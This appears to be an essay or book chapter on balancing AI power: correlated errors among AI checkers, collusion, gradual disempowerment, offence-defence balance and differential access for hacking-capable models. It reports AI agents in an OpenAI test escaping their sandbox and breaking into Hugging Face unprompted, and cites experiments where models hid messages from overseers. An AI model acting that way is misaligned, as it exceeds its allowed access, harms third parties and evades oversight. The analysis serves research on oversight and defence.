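The science-fiction writer David Brin argues that today's societies restrain powerful people, imperfectly but better than earlier societies did, by letting other powerful people expose and oppose them. He calls this reciprocal accountability. In Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes applying this to AI by rewarding systems, perhaps with electricity or memory, for pointing out one another's faults, including faults that no human would catch. People already do something similar when they hire lawyers to oppose other lawyers.

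Each system would need a lasting identity, with what *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* calls a "true name and an address in the real world". Otherwise a system that cheated could return under another name. Brin adds in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* that the systems should differ in type and design and compete fairly.

The engineer Eric Drexler would build checks into the way people use AI. Instead of giving a large task to one general agent, people could divide it among systems with different roles. Under human guidance, some would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. Drexler argues that people can readily prevent the systems from secretly cooperating against them, even if the systems are superintelligent, without making any of them less intelligent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods for preventing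 collusion, including limiting communication between the systems and giving them different designs, training data and goals, but reports that very few studies have tested whether they work.

Collusion is hard partly because everyone involved must stay silent. If each of ten AI systems had a 20% chance of reporting a plot (an invented figure) and decided independently, the chance that all ten would stay silent would be about 11% (0.8^10). If the ten were copies of one model and always decided alike, that chance would be 80%.

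Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants human institutions to balance each other too. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he identifies the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society as three centres of power. People value the progress these bring but fear any of them growing too strong. His remedy for monopoly, adversarial interoperability, means building products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission. For AI, this might mean a tool to move a customer's records and settings from one company's assistant to another's.

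Several centres of power don't automatically balance one another, though. Buterin (2020) warns in *Coordination, good and bad* that when only some parties coordinate, they can profit at everyone else's expense. Suppose three companies decide by majority vote how to divide $9 billion. Two of them can take $4.5 billion each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of them $5 billion to switch sides, and whoever loses out can make a better offer. No division is stable, and at every stage two companies gang up on the third. Colluders are also hard to identify, because they often do the same things as parties acting independently.

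### When checkers share blind spots

Suppose three AI systems check another system's work, and each misses 10% of the harmful cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose half of each system's misses have a shared cause, such as the same gap in their training data. All three then miss the same 5% of harmful cases. Each also independently misses about 5.3% of the remaining cases, which adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the share that all three miss. The total is about 5%, fifty times the figure for independent checkers.

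| Checkers | All miss, if misses are independent | If a tenth of each one's misses are shared | If half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Adding more checkers doesn't help with harmful cases that all of them miss. Three checkers that share a tenth of their misses let through about eleven times as many cases as three independent ones. These figures assume that harmful cases arise at random, but an attacker who knew about a shared blind spot would aim for it every time.

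### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second group of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

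A check can fail even if the checkers give different wrong answers, so it also matters whether they go wrong on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli converted the overlap in errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

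k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2 votes. Adding more similar models could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one item in a thousand. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that shared failure can look exactly like genuine agreement.

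Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items, but the models' mistakes overlapped almost as much on the easy ones, where the nine models were worth 2.7 independent votes. Ten people judging the same material were worth roughly four to six. So human judges share mistakes too, though apparently fewer.

Using models from different companies helps somewhat. In Kohli's test it made little difference, with an average correlation of 0.39 between model families and 0.44 within them. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found a larger gap, 0.34 compared with 0.53. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single judge. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that combining different models makes software more reliable, but less than half as much as expected if the models were independent.

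The most extreme figure comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates the problem, because a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

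Kim and colleagues found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, as did Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that the best models will catch each other's mistakes. But better models also make fewer mistakes, so fewer may get past all of them. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of cases, and all three share half of those misses. Together they miss about 5% of cases. If each missed only 2%, the share missed by all three would fall to about 1.6%, even if four fifths of their misses were shared.

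Shared errors can also concentrate power, even if no one owns more than one model. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. For those applicants, the result was close to having one employer decide for all 20.

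The evidence that models have the same ideas is weaker than the evidence that they make the same mistakes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 models from four companies for scientific hypotheses, and found that hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as alike as repeated answers from one model. It measured similarity by a method from an earlier paper on the "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that this kind of measure can mislead. Between 20% and 32% of answers that expressed different ideas still counted as highly similar because they answered the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

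### Copies, shared data and distillation

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives several reasons why models from different companies fail together. Developers train on much of the same public text, test against the same benchmarks, and sometimes distil or fine-tune from the same earlier models. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), researchers trained 20 student models on one teacher's answers, and all 20 closely matched the teacher and each other. The students also started from identical weights, so this is close to the worst case for similarity between models.

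A student model may even pick up traits that its training data don't seem to contain. A 2026 paper in *Nature* reported that language models can transmit behaviour through hidden signals in data, and *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls, have it write sequences of numbers, and remove anything that refers to owls. They then train a student on the numbers to see whether it comes to prefer owls too. The student and teacher start as the same model, so they are more closely related than most rivals are.

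Distillation doesn't have to pass on every fault. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied a teacher model that made a particular error in about 2% of its answers. A student model trained with one method made the error about two thirds as often as the teacher, while one trained with another method made it in none of 6,400 samples.

This matters for the argument that open models limit the power of closed ones. A developer that catches up through distillation gives customers an alternative, but its model may be bad at catching the errors of the model it learned from. Publishing weights has a similar limit. No single owner can easily direct a thousand organisations that run Kimi K3, but their copies all share the same blind spots. Three models trained from scratch by separate teams on different data might check one another better, even if all three were closed.

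### Failures that no single system causes

Rivals that reliably expose each other's cheating could still do great harm together. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes futures in which AI leads to human extinction without any one person or system causing it. A robust agent-agnostic process, such as a war or an economy, runs much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. In one of Critch's stories, automated companies trade more and more with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. A company that slowed down to protect people would lose business to one that didn't, so reforming or closing a single company would change little.

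One objection is that an AI that really served its company's shareholders should stop before it harmed them. That may be too much to expect of each company, because shareholders gain from their own company's output, while everybody bears any damage to the air, water or food supply. Each company could therefore serve its owners faithfully and the owners could still end up worse off.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process. Like Drago and Laine, they think institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, and they add that institutions also need people's spending. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did the work, workers would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what those workers want. Kulveit and colleagues also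 think even company owners and governments could lose control to the AI systems that act for them.

Competition drives the process, because a firm that closely supervises its AI systems makes slower decisions and loses customers to a firm that doesn't. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving people struggling to afford necessities. *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex blog post on Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, raises the related worry that AI systems may be better at goals somebody can measure, such as clicks or profit, than at vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. Rivalry between such systems would reward pursuing the measurable goals even more.

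Such scenarios are not inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of them, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI and governments that fail to change the rules for everyone at once. Competition once pushed factory owners to employ children, until laws that bound all of them largely ended the practice in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the laws. The outcome may depend on whether voters act while governments still need their work and taxes.

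### Experiments with groups of agents

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI systems into three kinds. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite sharing a goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate when goals differ but everyone could gain. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Their report describes experiments and real cases of each.

| Failure | Who did what | Result |
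|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Two driving models had to make way for emergency vehicles, one trained on American rules and one on Indian rules | They failed in 31 of 40 simulations; models without this training failed in 2 of 40 |
| Conflict | 15 language models shared fishing grounds, pastures or the right to pollute | With the best model, the resource survived in only 54% of runs |
| Conflict | Five language models played the governments of eight countries | All five escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available |
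| Collusion | German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 | Profit margins rose 28% where two stations competed |
| Collusion | One model tried to send another a hidden message past an equally capable overseer | GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% |

The language models in these experiments date mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models improve, since it comes from a lack of skill. Conflict and collusion come from incentives, and better models may be better at both. GPT-4 hid messages better than GPT-3.5 did, which fits that view. The behaviour of the OpenAI agents that left each other notes in 2026 may also fit it.

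Models also differ in how readily they cooperate. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of AI agents played a game in which each agent could give up resources to help others. Successful strategies passed from each generation of agents to the next. Groups of Claude models cooperated 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%, although the models had similar abilities. Developers can therefore influence how AI systems treat their rivals, but only for the systems they make.

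Having many systems available can also help criminals. Hammond and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can split a cyberattack into steps and give each to a different model. Each model may look safe when its developer tests it alone, and no developer sees the whole attack.

### A single dominant power

Bostrom's alternative is a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making authority at the top. It could be a world government, a dominant AI system, or a set of rules strong enough to bind everyone. A singleton could avoid many of these traps because it would have no rivals to take advantage of its restraint. It could pause a dangerous project for six months, forbid companies to remove human supervision, or protect a fishery.

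Replacing rivals with a single authority has the same drawback as Bostrom's panopticon, an extreme concentration of power that nobody outside could correct. If one of ten countries adopts a bad policy, people can compare it with the other nine and perhaps flee to one of them. Anyone who worries about AI-enabled coups therefore has good reason to prefer rivals, even badly behaved ones. More modestly, rivals could keep most of their independence but accept common rules on a few dangers. That could stop a race to the bottom while leaving other countries and companies able to object.

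### When rivalry is likely to help

Rival AI systems can restrain each other only if defence is reasonably effective. Others have time to notice and respond if a misbehaving system needs weeks to do serious damage. But if it can release an engineered virus in a day, well-behaved rivals can do little except help with the recovery, and each additional holder of such a system adds to the danger.

The number of rivals matters too. Two companies can collude more easily than twenty. Margins at the German petrol stations fit this pattern, rising 28% where there were two competitors but only 9% across all the areas with competition. With more rivals, though, at least one is more likely to be reckless, and each has more trouble watching the rest, because the number of pairs grows from three among three systems to 4,950 among a hundred. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests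 spreading data centres across democratic countries, keeping frontier AI available to many parties, and making sure the most powerful actors are responsible and accountable. A handful of strong, separately built systems seems safer than two or thousands, but nobody has good evidence for a particular number.

Rivals could avoid some races and conflicts by making agreements, but each needs to know that the others are keeping them. Hammond and colleagues name uncertainty about the other side and the inability to make believable promises as two major causes of damaging conflict. AI systems might handle these problems better than people do, because they could let each other inspect their code, or reveal secrets only on condition that the secrets aren't used against them. These ideas are mostly theoretical so far. Similar systems are worse at checking each other, but they could be better at keeping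 agreements. If a system expects a near-copy of itself to make the same choice it does, it has a reason to cooperate, because if it cheats, the other probably will too.

Somebody also has to settle disputes between the systems. If any one checker can raise an alarm, more checkers mean more false alarms. Three independent checkers that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases would together flag about 14%. People could require a majority instead, but then several systems that share a mistake can outvote one that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model, at 90.5%.

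If another AI makes the decision, similarity is again a problem, because the AI may favour systems like itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model did clearly better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

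People can judge one AI system's accusation against another more reliably when they can check the evidence without trusting either system. If a system reports a security flaw in a rival's software, an engineer can test whether an attack using that flaw works. But a human judge may have no way to tell whether a rival is subtly favouring its own developer when it gives strategic advice, as another system claims.

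## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

Effective defence matters as much for open models as it does for rival AI systems. Publishing a powerful model makes the world safer and leaves no gatekeeper in charge if the model helps far more people to protect themselves than to attack and the protection works, but it is reckless if a single attacker can get past all that protection. The offence-defence balance (how easy attacking is compared with defending) varies by kind of attack, and people can deliberately shift it.

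### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin set out a plan for shifting the balance towards defenders. He calls it d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He is enthusiastic about technology in general but would put the most effort into technologies that protect people, especially those that don't need a powerful authority to run them.

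He favours air filtering, cheap tests, wastewater monitoring and faster vaccines to protect against disease. He also wants operating systems that are hard to break into, and cryptography that lets people prove a fact about themselves, such as citizenship, without revealing who they are. To counter falsehoods, he likes Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve it. His physical defences include satellite internet and ways to live without long supply chains, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.

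Buterin's political argument starts from Switzerland, which has kept an unusually decentralised government partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently. If he is right, better defences reduce the risks of both misuse and concentrated power, because people who can protect themselves have less to fear from criminals and less reason to accept a gatekeeper who offers protection.

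He also thinks a central protector can be the source of the danger. In *d/acc* (2025), he points out that governments funded risky virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first example is disputed, but the second alone supports his argument that one authority's mistake can mislead everyone at once.

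D/acc does not call for publishing every model. Buterin criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence, because he thinks a world full of tools that favour attackers ends either in catastrophe or with a powerful protector in charge. In 2023 he wondered whether people might accept a ban on extremely advanced AI research combined with a rule that all permitted models be open source. In nine small online polls he had run, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting one company, government or international body monopolise it. People who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls are probably more suspicious of central authority than most.

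### If AI improves too quickly

Buterin concedes that d/acc might not keep up with AI. In *My techno-optimism* he doubts that a balance among many AI systems would last, since the strongest might improve itself and pull far ahead. Once AI systems are more powerful than people, he sees no force that could restore the balance. His experience with Ethereum adds to his doubt, because the share of the network that relied on one popular program fell from over 70% to under 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it.

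The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that his defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence could arrive in about six years, so society must also slow down the dangerous technologies. He answered in 2025 with two measures.

He would start with legal liability, making users pay for the harm they cause with AI. The companies that develop it or offer it as a service might have to pay too. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment on its way to causing a catastrophe, which would give every power company and laboratory a reason to improve its security. But this would punish some victims, and an organisation that can't afford to secure its computers couldn't pay for a catastrophe either.

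If liability were not enough, he would build the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures each week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could exempt a favoured army or company. That is an improvement on a switch that can target one country. But any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, so the plan gives them a great deal of central power even though he distrusts central protectors.

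Buterin sees both measures as temporary. He expects that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so somebody has to build defences in the meantime.

### When more effort helps attackers first

Scholars of war have often described the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked whether the ratio stays the same when both sides spend more. In simple models of invasions and hacking, they found that growth in both sides' spending favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

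In their invasion model, an army can attack at any of ten points and needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads out evenly. A unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. If each side has two units, the attacker sends one to each of two points, meets a fifth of a unit at both, and gets the equivalent of 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point and nothing gets through, because the attacker gains nothing by sending more than one unit to the same point.

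The hacking model concerns zero days, which are flaws that a program's makers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. If each side's discoveries are random and independent, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number. Unlike their model, the last column assumes that only half of all machines have installed each fix. It counts the flaws that the attacker has found and can use against a typical machine.

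| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Usable flaws if half the machines lack each fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 19 | 22 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 19 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

A tool that raises each side's discoveries from 10 to 50 nearly triples the number of zero days, but a better tool that raises them from 50 to 90 cuts it by almost two thirds. The benefit of giving everyone a better flaw-finding model therefore depends on how many flaws remain, which nobody knows for real software. The thousands of serious flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found could be most of the flaws in their software or a small fraction.

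In the last column, half the machines lack each fix. The attacker's position then keeps improving however many flaws the defender finds, and the stage that favours defence never arrives. The same happens if fewer than half of the machines get the fix in time.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that programmers add no new flaws, though in practice programmers do so constantly. They thought defenders would clearly have the advantage in the long run if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

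Their assumption that the two sides search independently may be too pessimistic. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. Shared blind spots make AI systems worse at checking one another, but here similarity helps the defender, who can run the attacker's model first and remove many of the flaws it would have found. This is a good argument for letting software makers use any model that attackers can get, but a weaker one for giving everyone the model on the same day.

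### When publication helps defence

A published model, like a published scientific paper, may help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research helps defenders more. Publication adds little danger if attackers would soon have discovered the same thing on their own. It helps defenders most if a cheap fix exists and can spread quickly.

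Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the attackers who gain most from published research are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. With open weights, this would include people who can run and modify a model but couldn't train one. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another researcher would soon have published the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead which decision the whole field should make, which is a sensible answer to the problem of many small releases adding up to a large danger.

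Their examples show how much the value of publication depends on the fix.

| What somebody publishes | Can people fix the problem? | How does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually, often within weeks | Through automatic updates, or immediately on a website |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only by giving up master keys | By hand, lock by lock |
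| How to make a new virus | Sometimes, though HIV still has no vaccine | To one person at a time |
| How to imitate somebody's voice | With difficulty, since people recognise each other by voice | Through new habits or the monitoring of calls |

Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published the master-key method in 2003. He came from computer security, where researchers normally publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Locksmiths, whose customers could not repair a lock by downloading an update, called him irresponsible.

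Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would aid misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. At the time, people mainly feared fake text and cloned voices, which exploit human habits. Models that find software flaws raise the same question within computer security, where openness has its best record.

Publishing a model that can find software flaws differs from publishing a single flaw. A researcher who finds one flaw can warn the company and wait for the repair before publishing it, but a developer that publishes a flaw-finding model lets everybody look for flaws in thousands of programs whose makers have had no such warning.

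### Engineered viruses

Biological attacks are much harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A software company can send an update to millions of phones overnight, but somebody has to design, test and manufacture a vaccine and then give it to people one by one. This is largely why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to limit AI that can engineer viruses.

Knowledge of an attack helps defenders less with physical and biological weapons than with software. Code that exploits a software flaw shows programmers what to repair, but Shevlane and Dafoe observe that plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker. Instructions for making a virus are probably somewhere in between. They might help scientists start on a vaccine, but people remain exposed until they receive it, and an attacker could choose a virus that is hard to vaccinate against.

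People who favour wide access can reply that many defences work without anyone knowing which virus is coming. Toner's list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Buterin would clean the air in buildings, much as nineteenth-century engineers curbed cholera by cleaning the water. He has supported air filters and research on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect air.

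Cleaner air, masks and staying at home multiply one another's effects. Suppose each infected person would infect three others (all the figures here are invented). If cleaner air halves this, each infects 1.5. If masks and staying at home prevent 40% of the remaining infections, each infects only 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection would bring about 59,000 new cases with no defences, 58 with cleaner air alone, and fewer than one with all three measures. Air filters would be worth having even if nobody ever made a virus with AI, because they would also help against influenza and the next natural pandemic.

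The reply makes a convincing case for building these defenses but is less convincing about when they will be ready. Buterin's story of a city that easily withstands a pandemic, using pocket air testers and vaccines that local hospitals can make, is set in 2042. Clean air also does little against a virus that spreads through blood or touch. Buterin noted in 2023 that a laboratory could make a genetic sequence to order and ship it within five days. That leaves little time to screen for dangerous orders, and a single supplier that doesn't screen could defeat the system.

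Defences are also hard to fund. Cleaner air protects everybody in a building, even those who didn't pay for it, so private companies will supply too little of it. Buterin wants new ways to fund such public goods without giving control to a central planner. For now, governments are the most likely buyers of large stockpiles, and only they can force every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Biological defence may therefore need more central authority than d/acc's name suggests.

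None of these measures requires the public to have a model's weights. A school can install air filters whether or not anyone can download a model with a virologist's expertise. AI could speed up work on vaccines and tests, but scientists could use it through a supervised service. The prospect of good biological defences is a reason to build them quickly, but it is a weak reason to publish, before they are ready, a model that could help make a pandemic virus.

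### The break-in at Hugging Face

Defenders also can't always rely on closed models. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and its staff investigated with an open-weight model after closed ones refused to help.

The attack began by accident at OpenAI. According to the company, its staff were using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real flaws, to measure how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The staff had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. They had tried to keep the models off the internet, but the models could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

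Agents had been misusing this service since May, when they began leaving each other notes on it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents started using another unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet.

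They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test. Although nobody had told them to attack the company, they found users' login credentials already exposed online and used them to get into its systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of its production infrastructure. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out serious alerts. The company reported the break-in publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the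 alarm in June.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events during the investigation. They first sent material from the log, including real attack commands, to leading closed models through APIs. The providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to work out the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

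Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let his staff do this work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He called open source the fastest way to give every defender the abilities that attackers already have, and the July letter on open weights made a similar claim. Delangue's business depends on open models. David Sacks concluded that American developers had no reason to restrict tasks that Chinese models would perform anyway. Willison worried that constraints meant to make people safer might be making them less safe (2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

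Hugging Face itself said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test, before an emergency, a model they can run themselves. That is good advice, because a company under attack can't wait for a provider to review its case and may have sound reasons not to send its secrets to another company's servers.

Alexander Martin of Recorded Future News reported that OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters. A developer can therefore fix the refusals without publishing any weights, if it approves defenders before they need help. But approval doesn't solve the privacy problem, and it lets the developer decide who counts as a defender.

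The incident is much weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The attacking agents ran on closed models whose developer had removed safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how many criminals would use an open model for the same purpose. GLM-5.2 did not refuse to handle attack code, as CAISI had also found in its tests. That was useful to Hugging Face, but it would be just as useful to a criminal.

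Hugging Face was also an unusually well-prepared victim. Unlike a small clinic, it employs AI specialists and has the hardware to run a large model. Another system detected the attack. Staff then used GLM-5.2 to analyze it, but they still had to fix the flaws and replace the credentials themselves. Nobody knows how much harm the quicker analysis prevented.

The investigators also did not need the most capable model. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was good enough to read the logs. There is therefore a strong case for defenders having some capable open model, but we would need other evidence to justify publishing each new frontier model immediately.

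### Fixes that reveal the flaw

Three months later, evidence from the same family of models suggested an advantage for attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working $1,000 attacks before users had the update.

An attacker can find a flaw by comparing a program's code before and after a fix, because the changes show which part was wrong. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone may be able to read a fix before users receive the update. Skilled hackers have long found flaws this way, but it took time and expertise, which gave everyone else a chance to update.

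This is a serious problem for the hopeful part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, in which a flaw is useless to attackers once the defender has found it. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, defenders might publish fixes for 50 while an attacker finds 10 alone. If everybody installed the fixes immediately, the attacker would have about five usable flaws. If half the machines lack each fix, the attacker has an average of 7.5 usable flaws per machine. If the attacker can also turn every published fix into an attack, that average rises to 30, most of them discovered by defenders.

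The number of known but unfixed flaws on a machine depends on how often fixes appear and how long its owner takes to install them. A hospital that receives ten fixes a month and takes a month to install each one has about ten such flaws at any time. If AI helps programmers find five times as many flaws, the hospital will have about fifty. It would have to install each fix within three days to get down to five. Faster discovery therefore makes a slow organisation less safe, even if defenders make every discovery.

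Software makers can solve part of the problem by delaying publication of a fix until the update is ready, saying little about the flaw at first, and installing updates automatically. But a hospital can't update everything at once, because an untested fix may stop a medical device from working. Old industrial equipment may never receive a fix, so its owners may have to disconnect it from the internet or replace it.

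Wide access is likely to help the maker of a browser that updates itself within days much more than it helps a hospital or water company that updates slowly. Keeping the best models closed doesn't remove the danger to these slower organisations. When Glasswing's partners publish repairs to flaws they found with a restricted model, anyone running GLM-5.3 can study those repairs for ways to attack systems that haven't installed them.

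## Can defenders be given powerful AI before attackers get it?

If published repairs show attackers where the flaws are, defenders need to repair their software and install the updates before attackers have a capable model. Differential access is meant to make this possible by giving defenders a capability earlier, or more fully, than likely attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried it on a large scale in 2026. Defenders gained several months and found a great many serious flaws, but in that time they repaired only a small share of those in volunteer-run software.

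### Promote, manage or deny

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, introduced the term "differential access" in May 2025, in a framework for developers whose models are good at hacking. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) explains that "differential" refers to the gap between attackers and defenders. A developer can widen the gap by keeping attackers out or by helping defenders use the AI they have. The framework offers three approaches.

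| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the capability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, for instance when open models can already do the same | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Early access and funding for companies that build security tools for power and water systems |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Approved researchers can have the model show that a flaw is exploitable, but not plan a whole attack |
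| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as giving a criminal gang the hacking ability of a state | A handful of closely supervised defenders | A government runs the model itself and tests other organisations' defences for them |

To choose among them, a developer first rates the model's hacking skill from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state). The rating is the model's highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of hacking and 5 at another is rated 5. The developer should also allow for what customers could add cheaply, such as better tools or further training. The developer then sets a goal, which should be as narrow as possible. "Make open-source software safer" leaves thousands of candidates for access, while "find flaws in code already in wide use" points to security researchers.

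The developer judges each candidate by how many people depend on it and how well it could use and protect the model. Apple and Microsoft do well on both counts. A water company may be vital to a city but have nobody who could run such a tool, so it needs staff and training along with access. An independent security researcher may have the skill without being vital to anyone. Under the framework, the developer would generally serve the vital organisations first.

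Even under "deny by default", the framework is meant to benefit some defenders. Restriction doesn't stop a rival state from building its own model, a thief from stealing one or an open developer from catching up. If defenders have had no help by then, they will face the first attacks unprepared. This is a strong argument against simply locking a dangerous model away, but helping defenders requires giving access to very few people. For example, a government team can use the model to test a power company's network and share its findings without giving the company access.

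### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic did something close to this in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

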